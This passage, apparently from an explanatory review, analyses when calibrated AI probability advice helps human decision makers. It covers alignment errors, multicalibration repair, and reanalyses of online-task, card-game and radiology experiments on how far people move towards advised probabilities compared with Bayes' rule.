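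If alignment holds exactly, the best policy is monotone whatever the utilities are, so requiring monotonicity loses no utility. The best policy is to say yes wherever the true chance exceeds the threshold $p^*$. Under alignment, if the true chance exceeds $p^*$ at one combination of own confidence and advised probability, it also does so at every combination where both are at least as high. For each level of own confidence there is therefore one cut-off, and the person should say yes whenever the advised probability is above it. For example, a doctor who starts at 60% might treat at any advice above 30%, while one who starts at 20% might wait for advice above 70%. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses this cut-off form to study learning.

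When alignment fails, the maximum alignment error measures the worst violation. It is the largest amount by which the true chance in one cell exceeds the true chance in another cell whose two figures are both at least as high. In the table above, this is 80% minus 20%, or 0.6. The expected alignment error averages the violations over all ordered pairs of cells, counting pairs in the right order as zero. The six occupied cells form 20 such pairs if each cell is also paired with itself. Two of the pairs have a violation of 0.6, so the average is 1.2 divided by 20, or 0.06.

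A further theorem in the 2023 paper limits the loss when alignment is imperfect. If the maximum alignment error is $\alpha$, the gap between the best policy and the best monotone policy is at most

$$\alpha\left[u(1,1)-u(0,1)+\tfrac{3}{2}\big(u(0,0)-u(0,1)\big)\right].$$

If a correct decision scores one point and a wrong one scores zero, the bracketed term equals 2.5, so an alignment error of 0.04 can reduce the score by at most 0.1 points per case.

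A short argument shows why such a limit exists. One monotone policy is to decide yes in a cell whenever the true chance is above 50% in that cell or in any cell whose figures are no higher. This policy is wrong only in cells where the true chance $p$ is below 50% but a lower cell's is above it, and $p$ is then less than $\alpha$ below 50%. A wrong yes in such a cell loses $(1-p)-p=1-2p$ points, which is less than $2\alpha$. For these utilities, this limit is slightly tighter than the theorem's. In the table, the doctor following this policy would treat the troublesome 20% group, which makes it the best monotone policy there.

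However, both limits can be far above the actual loss. The table has an alignment error of 0.6, so the theorem's limit is 1.5 points per case, although no policy can score more than one. The actual loss is 0.10, because the mistake loses 0.6 of a point per affected patient and affects only a sixth of patients. The loss depends on how many cases are in the cells that violate the order and on whether the violation crosses the decision threshold. If the true chance were 90% in one cell and 60% in a higher one, the alignment error would be 0.3, but a doctor with a threshold of 50% would lose nothing, since treatment is right in both cells. The maximum and average errors both ignore the number of cases and the threshold, so the average gives a pair of nearly empty cells the same weight as a pair with hundreds of patients. But unlike a direct measure of loss, alignment protects every decision maker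 at once, including those whose thresholds the AI's designers don't know.

In real data, the errors vary widely. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report maximum errors for four of the tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people. The smallest is 0.065, for the city photographs, and the largest is 0.673, for a task in which people judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The city figure comes from 4,543 answers in 40 cells, or about 114 per cell. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of up to about 0.066, and the maximum error is taken from the worst-looking pair, so chance alone could produce an error of 0.065 even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Chance could explain the census figure only if some of the cells were nearly empty.

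A monotone decision maker may lose very little even when alignment is clearly violated. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied the alignment between groups, with maximum errors from 0.06 to 0.20. They calculated that the best monotone guesses would be only barely less accurate in groups with worse alignment. The theorem limits the loss to half a point per case when the error is 0.20.

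### Repairing the advice with multicalibration

Designers can restore alignment by changing what the AI reports. The method uses multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups. Here, the groups are the cases that share the same own confidence. Among patients whom the doctor puts at 60%, those to whom the AI gives 80% must be ill 80% of the time, and the same must hold at every other level of own confidence:

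$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)=b\quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } b.$$

Alignment follows because the true chance now depends only on $b$ and rises with it. If the true share in every cell is only within three percentage points of the AI's figure, no violation of alignment can exceed six points, because each of the two cells compared contributes at most three.

To repair the example, we replace each of the AI's figures with the share of patients who are ill in that cell.

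| Doctor's own confidence | AI's original figure | Repaired figure | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 100 |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 100 |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 100 |

The repaired AI gives only two figures, 20% and 80%. A doctor who treats whenever the figure is 80% follows a monotone policy and is right for 480 of the 600 patients, which matches the best policy's score of 0.80. The AI was calibrated both before and after the repair, although the repair changed the figure for most patients.

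The repair works because it takes the doctor's own confidence into account. An original AI figure of 50% becomes 80% if the doctor's confidence was 50%, and 20% if it was 60%. The repaired figure already includes whatever the doctor's confidence adds, so the doctor should adopt it unchanged. Hullman accepts that calibration is enough in this situation, where the doctor has nothing further to add to the prediction. The doctor's judgment still matters as an input to the AI, but the hospital could apply the threshold to the repaired figure automatically without losing accuracy, unless the doctor knows something that their stated confidence didn't convey.

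Alignment is a weaker condition than multicalibration. If the doctor and the AI are calibrated and conditionally independent, and the base rate is 50%, then the true chance is 78% when the doctor's own confidence is 60% and the AI advises 70%. The AI is therefore not multicalibrated, but it is aligned, because the true chance rises with both the doctor's confidence and the AI's advice. A doctor who multiplies the two odds can make the best decisions with this AI without changing it.

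The repair guarantees that some monotone policy is as good as the best policy, but people may use a different one and decide badly. With the repaired figures, a doctor who averages the AI's figure with their own confidence makes the right decision for every group, even though the revised confidence is often wrong. A doctor who moves only a tenth of the way toward the AI's figure goes from 60% to 56% after seeing 20%, and so treats a group in which few are ill. That doctor scores 0.70, no better than the best monotone policy did before the repair. A doctor who ignores the AI still scores 0.60.

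### Estimating the repaired figures

Designers don't have a table of the true chances, so they have to estimate one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a procedure called uniform mass histogram binning. The designers collect cases for which they know the person's own confidence, the AI's figure and the outcome. They group these cases by the person's confidence, sort each group by the AI's figure, and divide it into bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin, they compute the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. For a new case, the AI finds the bin that matches the person's confidence and its own original figure, and reports that bin's share.

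The hard part is collecting the data. Developers can usually check calibration on the data they used to build and test a model, but those data rarely include what a doctor thought before seeing the model's output. Hullman suspects that in fields like medicine, calibration is still mostly evaluated before an expert starts using the model, and only sporadically afterward. She is also unsure whether multicalibration, which became popular because of concerns about fairness between groups, is realistic in many settings where the predictions are about people.

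Suppose there are four levels of own confidence with five bins in each, or 20 bins in all. Estimating a share near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 cases per bin, or about 1,900 in total. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many, or about 7,700. Both totals assume that the levels of confidence are equally common. If doctors are very confident in only one case in 20, filling the five bins for that level with 96 cases each takes about 9,600 cases in total. Using fewer bins reduces the number of cases needed, but it also merges AI figures that differ for good reason.

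Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used four levels and five bins in the card game, and recruited 302 people just to provide the data. They also had an advantage that no hospital has, because they knew the exact share of red cards in every pile. Averaging those shares gave more reliable estimates than using the colours of the cards drawn would have. In the group with the worst alignment, the procedure only partly corrected the problem, reducing the maximum error from 0.20 to 0.12.

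Another problem is that a table fitted to a whole department's data describes what 60% means on average, but one doctor's 60% may be another's 80%. An AI aligned with the department as a whole can therefore be misaligned with some of its doctors. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also warn that noise in people's reported confidence can affect both the measurement of alignment and the repair. And since the AI needs the doctor's confidence before reporting its figure, the doctor must commit to a first answer on every case. The veterinary radiologists who had to do that rarely changed their minds afterward.

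### Is a monotone decision maker rational?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe guesses that are monotone in both confidence values as the guesses of rational decision makers. In decision theory, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility given their beliefs. The first table shows that such a person's guesses need not be monotone. A doctor who knows the table, starts at 60% and sees advice of 50% should put the chance of illness at 20% and send the patient home, but after advice of 40% the same doctor should treat. Rational people who know the joint distribution of own confidence, advice and outcomes will always use the advice as well as possible, so the theorem can't mean that rational people are unable to use calibrated advice.

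The assumption makes much more sense for a doctor who doesn't know the table. Suppose the doctor knows that both sets of figures are calibrated and that half of all patients are ill, but not how the two sources of information are related. The doctor thinks it 90% likely that they are independent once the outcome is known, and 10% likely that the table is correct. If they are independent, advice of 50% matches the base rate, so a doctor at 60% should stay at 60%. If the table is correct, the chance of illness is 20%. A doctor at 60% sees advice of 50% a third of the time under either possibility, so seeing it doesn't change the 90% and 10% probabilities. The doctor's revised confidence should be $0.9\times60\%+0.1\times20\%=56\%$, and the doctor should treat.

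By Bayes' rule, the same beliefs should give the doctor 52% confidence after advice of 40% and 85% after advice of 80%. Confidence therefore rises with the advice, and the decisions are monotone. Sending the patient home after advice of 50% would be the better choice only if the doctor gave the table more than a 25% chance of being correct. Confidence would stop being monotone once that chance passed about 16%.

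So a monotone policy can be rational for someone who has no particular reason to expect a reversal, but wrong for someone who has seen the figures. "Reasonable default under ignorance" would describe it more accurately than "rational". Even this default has exceptions, since someone with good reason to think that a faulty AI gives extreme figures is right to respond less to 95% than to 70%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reply that the person is unlikely to discover the best policy. Someone who generally trusts higher figures more would have to learn that a prediction with lower confidence sometimes deserves more trust, and they could not identify these cases from the advice alone. In support, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, without alignment, the unavoidable loss from learning the best policy grows with the number of combinations of the person's own confidence and the AI's advice.

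The reply is more convincing when there are few combinations of confidence and advice and the person sees the outcomes. In the six-cell example, a doctor who recorded outcomes by cell would soon notice the reversal. About ten of the first 60 patients would fall in the troublesome cell, and fewer than five of those ten would be ill about 97% of the time. With four levels of own confidence and twelve of advice, ten patients per cell would take at least 480 patients, and few people can remember outcomes in that much detail. Outcomes may also be missing. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so if it wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers, it can't discover the mistake from its own records.

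The reply therefore supports predicting monotone decisions from people who have little feedback or many kinds of case to track. It gives much less reason to expect them from someone who has a table of past outcomes for each combination of figures. An organisation with enough data to repair the AI's figures would have that table, and could show it to its staff instead of changing what the AI reports.

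## When people are shown a probability, does their confidence rise with it?

On average, it does. In the two studies that test the question most directly, people who saw a higher probability ended up more confident of the outcome, or more likely to bet on it, whether they had first thought it likely or unlikely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed answers that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected online for the first study, published in 2023, and ran the card game for the second in 2025. The advice came from earlier participants in the first study, and the experimenters set it in the second, so neither used the output of a trained AI model.

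### Advice from a crowd

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave each participant one of four tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers. Participants judged which of two art periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described by census data earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered each question, saw the advice, and answered again. Participants read in the instructions that the advice was 80% accurate, and they did not learn during the experiment whether any answer was right.

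To produce the advice, the researchers averaged the answers that about 50 earlier people had given to the same questions without help. They then randomized the advice for each new participant, with a 25% chance of moving the average towards the correct answer by 20% of the slider's length, a 25% chance of moving it equally far in the wrong direction, and a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged. For example, if the earlier people on average gave a 60% chance that a photograph of Chicago showed Chicago, a new participant would see 40%, 60% or 80%.

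This procedure supplied the advice in all four tasks, so the 2023 paper's "classifier" was a crowd with random noise added. A real model gave advice only in a fifth task, in which dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The 2023 paper left that task out. AIMS's *HAIID*, a Stanford lab's catalogue entry for the dataset, also lists five tasks and mentions recorded model advice only for the dermatology one.

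A crowd's average can still be used to test how people respond to a number, as long as they believe the number comes from an AI. However, Vodrahalli and colleagues told only about half of the participants that the advice came from an AI, and told the rest that the same advice came from a human. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez pooled the two groups because the figures were identical and the labels were assigned at random.

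The label made some difference to how often people changed their answers. On the art task, they changed 52.3% of their answers when the advice had an AI label and 46.0% when it had a human one. On the sarcasm task, which most participants thought humans judge better, the rates were 34.0% and 39.8%. Among the answers that changed, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in how much weight people gave the advice. Pooling the two labels therefore probably affects the size of the average shift more than its direction.

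### The shift at three levels of own confidence

For the reanalysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept the US participants who had been told that the advice was 80% accurate, which left 15,063 predictions from 471 people. In each task, they divided the first answers into three groups of about equal size, according to whether the participant's own confidence was low, middle or high. They divided the advice into eight bands of equal width, then averaged the shift in each of the 24 combinations of group and band.

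The average shift rose with the advised probability in all four tasks and at all three levels of people's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that people take a higher advised probability as a sign that the outcome is more likely, whatever they thought beforehand. They also conclude that this supports their assumption of monotone decision policies.

The result supports half of that assumption. Comparing shifts at the same level of own confidence tests whether people respond monotonically to the advice. A monotone policy also requires that, given the same advice, someone who starts out more confident doesn't end up less confident. The doctor who goes from 60% to 80% but from 70% only to 75% violates this requirement, yet would still fit the chart of shifts. With only three widely spaced levels of own confidence, a reversal between starting points this close would not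 be visible anyway.

The levels are also wide. On the art task, the middle one runs from 25% to 74%, so it combines people who leaned towards one period with people who leaned towards the other. Within it, the people who saw high advice may have started higher than those who saw low advice, because people and the AI were judging the same kind of painting. People who move part of the way to the advice rise less if they start higher, so the mixture should flatten the pattern and is unlikely to have created it.

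The payment scheme is another reason not to read much into the size of the shifts. Participants earned a bonus in proportion to how far they set the slider towards the correct answer, less how far they set it towards the wrong one. If $x$ runs from $-1$ at the first option to $1$ at the second, someone who is 60% sure of the second option expects to score $0.6x-0.4x=0.2x$, so they would earn the most on average by dragging the slider all the way to $x=1$. Many people evidently didn't do this, since a third of first answers on the art task lay between 25% and 74%. But anyone who did would show a shift only when they switched sides, so smaller changes of mind may not appear in the data.

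Many answers hardly moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted an answer as changed if it moved by at least 3.5% of the scale, the width of the slider's knob. By that standard, people changed between 34% and 54.5% of their answers, depending on the task and the label. Each average therefore combines many shifts near zero with some large ones. It can rise because more people react to a higher figure or because those who react change their answers more.

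Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to separate these two steps, which they call activation and integration. In their model of activation, raising the advice's confidence by one standard deviation increased the odds that people changed their answers by about 24%. They found smaller effects in the same direction in groups of about 200 people each from Britain and Asia. The effect also shrank when people heard more favorable descriptions of the advice. When the instructions for the art task put the advice's accuracy at 95% instead of 80%, its confidence no longer had a significant effect on whether people changed their answers.

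In their model of integration, the coefficient for the confidence of the advice is 0.025, while the one for whether the advice agrees with the first answer is 0.661. We would expect a near-zero coefficient for confidence even if everyone responded strongly and in the right direction, because the outcome is the increase in a person's certainty about their own first choice. More confident advice should raise that certainty when it agrees with the choice and lower it when it disagrees. The model fits one coefficient to both cases, so the two effects largely cancel.

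### Did the advice cause the rise?

A rising average shift doesn't prove that the advice moved anyone, because the advised probability also tends to be higher when the question contains more evidence for the answer. Suppose someone answers "40% Chicago" for each of two photographs, but the crowd's average is 30% for one and 80% for the other. The second photograph probably contains clues that this person missed. If a second look takes them a fifth of the way to the crowd's average, they will go from 40% to 38% on the first photograph and to 48% on the second. Their shift then rises with the crowd's average, from minus two points to plus eight, even though they saw no advice.

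Everyone in the experiment got a second look at each question. The reanalysis sorted the answers by the advice people saw, which combined the crowd's average with the random alteration. Part of the rise could therefore come from people reconsidering their answers rather than from the advice.

The random alteration can remove this problem. For a photograph of Chicago that the crowd put at 60%, participants saw 40%, 60% or 80%, chosen at random. They all looked at the same photograph, so second thoughts should affect the three groups equally. If those who saw 80% ended up more confident than those who saw 40%, the number itself must have made the difference. Because participants gave their first answers before seeing the altered figure, an analyst could also make this comparison separately for people whose first answers were low, middling or high.

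There is enough data for this. The cities task, which had the fewest participants in the original study (94), produced about 3,000 revised answers. About 750 of these followed advice that had moved towards the truth, and about 750 followed advice that had moved away from it. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two average shifts has a standard error of 1.3 points. If people move a fifth of the way to the advice, the 40-point gap between the two kinds of advice would produce an eight-point difference between the averages, which even a third of the answers would be enough to detect. The gap is smaller for photographs on which the crowd was nearly certain, because a 20-point move would go past the end of the scale.

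Such an analysis would show whether raising a displayed probability raises people's confidence on average. It would reveal less about the shape of the response, because it compares probabilities 20 or 40 points apart. It could miss a dip between 85% and 95%, for example.

### Alignment and accuracy in the four tasks

The 2023 paper also uses the four tasks to test its theorem that monotone decision makers can't get the full benefit of misaligned advice. It measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurs gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case in which it doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

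| Task | Maximum alignment error | AUC, person alone | AUC, advice alone | AUC, person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Art | 0.058 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Census | 0.298 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

These alignment errors are smaller than the ones Corvelo Benz and colleagues reported in 2026 for the same tasks. The 2026 paper used 40 cells for the cities task, while the 2023 paper used 24 and ignored any with fewer than 30 answers. The largest violation tends to grow when there are more cells with fewer answers in each.

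People with advice did better than people alone in every task, but they did better than the advice alone only on cities, where alignment was best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present this as support for the theorem, but the support is weak. People with advice beat the advice by 0.3 points on cities, and they fell short of it by only 0.1 on census, where alignment was worst. The largest shortfall, 4.7 points, was on art, where alignment was second best.

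Ranking by accuracy gives a different order again. The next table shows the accuracy that Vodrahalli and colleagues report, with gains in percentage points. The last column accounts for the random alterations.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Gain, human label | Gain, AI label | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 72.5% | 3.7 | 6.2 | 80.5% |
| Art | 65.7% | 7.1 | 11.8 | 76.6% |
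| Sarcasm | 73.1% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 78.9% |
| Census | 70.5% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 73.4% |

With the two labels averaged, people ended about three points below the advice on cities and level with it on census. By this measure, they made worse use of the best-aligned advice than of the worst-aligned. AUC measures how well people rank cases across every possible threshold, whereas accuracy uses only the midpoint of the slider, so the two measures can disagree even when both are correct. But a conclusion about alignment is not secure if it depends on which measure we choose.

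The AUC gain from advice was larger on the two better-aligned tasks, art (9.3 points) and cities (5.7), than on sarcasm (4.0) and census (2.6). But the advice also outperformed people alone by more on art, where its AUC was 14 points higher, than on census, where it was less than three points higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that comparing four different tasks can't show that better alignment would help people within any one of them.

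Each task also contained only 32 questions, so thousands of answers rest on very few facts. On the census task, the share of people who answered correctly without advice averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points between questions. A spread that large is possible only if most participants were wrong on some questions. The earlier people who supplied the advice probably misjudged the same questions, so participants' own confidence and the advice would both have strongly favored the wrong answer. A few such questions could account for much of the alignment error. An AI trained on income records might have made different mistakes, and its advice could have been better or worse aligned.

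### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used the card game to vary the alignment while keeping the task the same. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile and judged the pile before and after seeing the AI's probability of red. In the first three groups, the researchers varied which 21 cards the players saw and left the AI unchanged.

One group saw a fair sample of the pile. For the other two groups, the program drew cards one at a time, with each card of one colour four times as likely to come up as each card of the other. This moved the share of red cards shown away from the AI's figure in the second group, and towards it, often past it, in the third.

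The pull damages alignment. Suppose the AI gives a 54% chance of red for each of two piles, one with 45 red cards (69%) and one with 25 (38%). For the redder pile, the program favours black, so the player sees about 9 red cards out of 21. For the other pile, it favours red, so the player sees about 14. Players will therefore be more confident of red when red is less likely, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

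The maximum alignment error was 0.06 with fair samples, 0.10 when the cards exaggerated the difference from the AI's figure, and 0.20 when they were biased towards that figure. A fourth group saw cards drawn in the same way as the 0.20 group, but multicalibrating the AI's figures reduced the error to 0.12.

Of the 703 people recruited, 302 supplied data only for the repair. The other 401 formed the four groups, and the researchers excluded 61 of them for giving unusual answers in at least two of three simple test rounds, leaving 340 players. The exclusions make sense as a check on attention, but they also remove people who use the confidence scale in odd ways, and those people may be the most likely to respond oddly to advice.

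In every group, the share of players whose final guess was red rose with the AI's figure and with their own initial confidence. The share whose first guess was red, before they saw the AI's figure, also rose with their initial confidence. So the card game supports both parts of the monotonicity assumption, while the 2023 chart of shifts supports only the part about advice. The researchers again used averages, here across four levels of initial confidence, and left out cells with ten or fewer observations.

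The finding is about guesses, although the game also recorded players' revised confidence. A guess shows at most which side of 50% a player's confidence is on, and may not show even that. In the paper's sample round, the player starts at 23%, sees an AI figure of 69%, revises to 30%, and then bets on red anyway. Averaging players' revised confidence for each AI figure would have tested the question more directly, and would have picked up changes that don't cross 50%.

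Players also saw the card and their winnings after each round, so some of the rise might reflect trust they built up during the game. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no feedback and could not build trust this way.

### Did better alignment help the players?

Luck decides who wins a round, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often the final guess matched the best guess, which is red whenever more than half the pile is red. They calculated this rate separately for rounds where the first guess was right and rounds where it was wrong, because the groups differed in how often the cards misled people.

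When the first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than those in the worst-aligned group. Under the researchers' statistical model, the odds were more than 100 to 1 that better alignment went with a higher rate of switching (an evidence ratio above 100). The effect on winnings is smaller. In a pile that is 60% red, the best guess wins 60% of the time and the other guess 40%, so 15 more best guesses in 100 rounds produce three more wins on average.

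The theorem about monotone policies does not explain this difference, because the players' actual accuracy differed more between groups than the accuracy of the best monotone guesses did. The players in the worst-aligned group could have done better with guesses that were still monotone.

One explanation is that, in the better-aligned groups, the AI's advice was clearer when players had guessed wrong. In the example above, the pile is 69% red, but the player sees mostly black cards and guesses black. The AI's 54% barely favours red, so it gives the player little reason to switch. In the group whose cards exaggerate the difference, the AI gives 31% for a pile that is 46% red. The player sees about 15 red cards out of 21 and wrongly guesses red, but the AI's figure clearly favours black. Someone who responds to both figures in the same way will correct the second mistake more often than the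 first.

Consistent with this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez observe that the AI and the player's first guess disagreed in more kinds of round when alignment was better. Separating rounds by whether the first guess was right doesn't remove the difference, because the AI's figures in rounds where it was wrong still vary from group to group. The gain of 0.15 therefore measures the combined effect of better alignment and more decisive advice.

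The test of multicalibration is a fairer comparison because both groups saw the same kinds of piles and the same biased cards, and only the AI's figures differed. Multicalibration raised the matching rate by about 0.02, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence ratio was again above 100 for rounds with a correct first guess, but only 2.59 for rounds with a wrong one, which gives a 72% probability that multicalibration helped in those rounds.

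Better calibration probably didn't cause this small gain, because the average calibration error barely changed, from 0.036 before the repair to 0.033 after it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit if more data and finer bins reduce the alignment error further. That is plausible, because the repair removed less than half of the maximum error. But we can't tell how large the benefit would be from the fair-sample group, which had an error of 0.06, because its players also saw more representative cards.

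### Advice from real models

The dermatology task comes closest to the situation the theory describes. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and showed its probabilities to 37 dermatologists. The model was well calibrated on the study's images, with an average calibration error of 0.068, and its advice was right for 83.3% of them. Among dermatologists who believed the advice came from an AI, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%, and average confidence in the right answer also rose.

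The dermatologists changed about 30% of their answers, fewer than the online participants did. They changed answers more often when the advice was more confident, with the odds rising about 30% for each standard deviation of advice confidence. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change an answer. These results make it likely that the dermatologists' confidence followed the model's probability, but Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report the shift at each advised probability, which could be calculated from the released data. The catalogue lists 152 items, and subtracting the four sets of 32 leaves about 24 lesions, so there should be just under 900 answers. That is about 37 for each of the 24 cells in the 2023 reanalysis, enough for a rough estimate.

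*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides further indirect evidence. It found that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve people's final answers, even if its original figures were well calibrated. This could not happen if people ignored how high the displayed figure was.

Most tests with language models have measured how much people trust a model's answers, rather than how much they change their own earlier judgments. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with people's confidence that those answers were right. People overestimated the model, especially when its explanations were long. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers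 from wrong ones. This suggests that people's confidence in an answer rises with the certainty expressed in words.

In ordinary use, a probability may also arrive during a conversation, along with arguments and replies to the user's questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that most experiments have restricted advice to fixed formats, such as a binary cue or a written explanation, and that nobody yet knows how people adjust to advice over repeated natural conversations.

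### From averages to individuals

The rise in average confidence helps predict how a group will react. If a hospital's software starts to show higher probabilities for some kind of case, its doctors will probably become more confident on average in those cases, and more of them will treat. The two studies support this kind of prediction for short tasks with a number on a screen, and most strongly for large changes in the number.

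Average confidence can rise with the advised probability even if some people's confidence falls, so a rising average is not enough to support a theory of the individual decision maker. The existing data include too few answers per person to identify the people who respond backwards. In the four online tasks, each participant saw about eight figures that chance had moved towards the truth and about eight that it had moved away. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between one person's two averages has a standard error of 12.5 points. Someone who moves a fifth of the way to the advice should show a difference of about eight points, so roughly a quarter of such people would appear to respond backwards by chance.

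## How far do people move towards the advised probability, compared with Bayes' rule?

In the most detailed experiment, radiologists moved much less than Bayes' rule would require if all the AI's information were new to them. Evidence strong enough to multiply the odds of disease by 16 only about doubled the radiologists' estimate of those odds. But the radiologists were looking at the same X-rays as the AI, so some of its information wasn't new to them. They seem not to have allowed for this, and so they sometimes moved too far or in the wrong direction.

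### Two yardsticks

The weight on advice is the share of the distance from their initial estimate to the AI's figure that a person moves. Researchers can calculate it without knowing how accurate the AI is, so it can't show whether the person moved far enough.

To compare people with Bayes' rule, economists often use a formula that David Grether published in 1980. If $L$ is the likelihood ratio of the advice, then

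$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^{\delta}\times L^{\beta}.$$

When both exponents equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. A $\beta$ below 1 means the person underreacts to the advice, and a $\delta$ below 1 means they give too little weight to their own starting point. On the log-odds scale, the exponents are the weights on the advice and the starting point.

Suppose a doctor starts at 30% and sees advice of 80% from a calibrated, independent AI, and the base rate is 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the advice multiplies the doctor's odds of 0.43 by 4, giving 1.71, or 63%. A doctor who halves the advice's log odds multiplies by 2, the square root of 4, and gets 0.86, or 46%. The table shows the results for both doctors with other advice.

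| Advised probability | Bayes' rule | Weight on advice | Half the log odds | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | −0.78 | 26% | −0.41 |
| 60% | 39% | 0.30 | 34% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.66 | 46% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.54 |

Each doctor follows a single rule, but the weight on advice changes with every row. An average weight of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that people underreact, because 0.30 is exactly right for this doctor when the advice is 60%.

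A low $\beta$ doesn't prove irrationality either. As Kovach and colleagues explain, the person may be misapplying Bayes' rule, or may be applying it correctly with a mistaken idea of how informative the advice is. If the doctor believes that advice of 80% is only twice as common among the ill as among the healthy, Bayes' rule gives 46%.

### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Most came through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% of the 227 had used AI tools for radiology before.

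The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the patient's X-ray to give a probability for each of a list of medical conditions. The radiologists worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, and all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each medical condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

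Agarwal and colleagues combined three designs, because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice might remember the first reading.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each patient once, 15 under each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Each patient first without the AI, then with it |

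The radiologists had an unusually thorough introduction to the AI. They read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test that included a question about what an 80% prediction means.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study judged accuracy against the assessments of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai Hospital. A patient counted as having a condition if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. By this standard, 14.7% of the cases were positive.

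The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85, but showing its probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points from the panel's verdict, counting a positive as 100% and a negative as 0%. Seeing the AI's probabilities increased this distance by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Seeing the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could use at least some extra information.

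The average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it gave a probability below 20%, and hurt when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent. About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI.

### Did their assessments rise with the AI's probability?

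The radiologists' probabilities rose with the AI's when they could see the AI's figure, but also when they couldn't. Among patients whom the panel called positive, the unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities to those for whom the AI's figure was higher, and the same was true among the negative patients. So the rise alone is not evidence that anyone followed the advice. It does show that the radiologists' information overlapped with the AI's, since independent sources would have no such relationship among patients with the same panel verdict.

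In the first two designs, the patients each radiologist assessed with the AI's advice were chosen at random, so we can isolate the advice's effect. On average, showing the AI's probability lowered the radiologists' own probabilities when the AI's was below 20% and raised them when it was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists' probabilities therefore rose more steeply with the AI's when they could see it, at least up to 60%. The AI gave very few patients a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about that range.

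These averages also combine radiologists with different starting points. They support the claim that confidence rises with the advised probability, but they don't test it with the radiologists' own confidence held fixed.

Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between those probabilities and their own by 18.3%, from about 21 points to 17. If every radiologist had moved the same share of the way towards the AI's probability, the weight on advice would have been about 0.18. In the second design, a probability that a radiologist had seen in an earlier session had no such effect, which suggests that two weeks were enough to forget it.

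### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether the radiologists made two errors. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight ($\beta$ is lower than $\delta$). The second is dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's information as independent of their own when it isn't.

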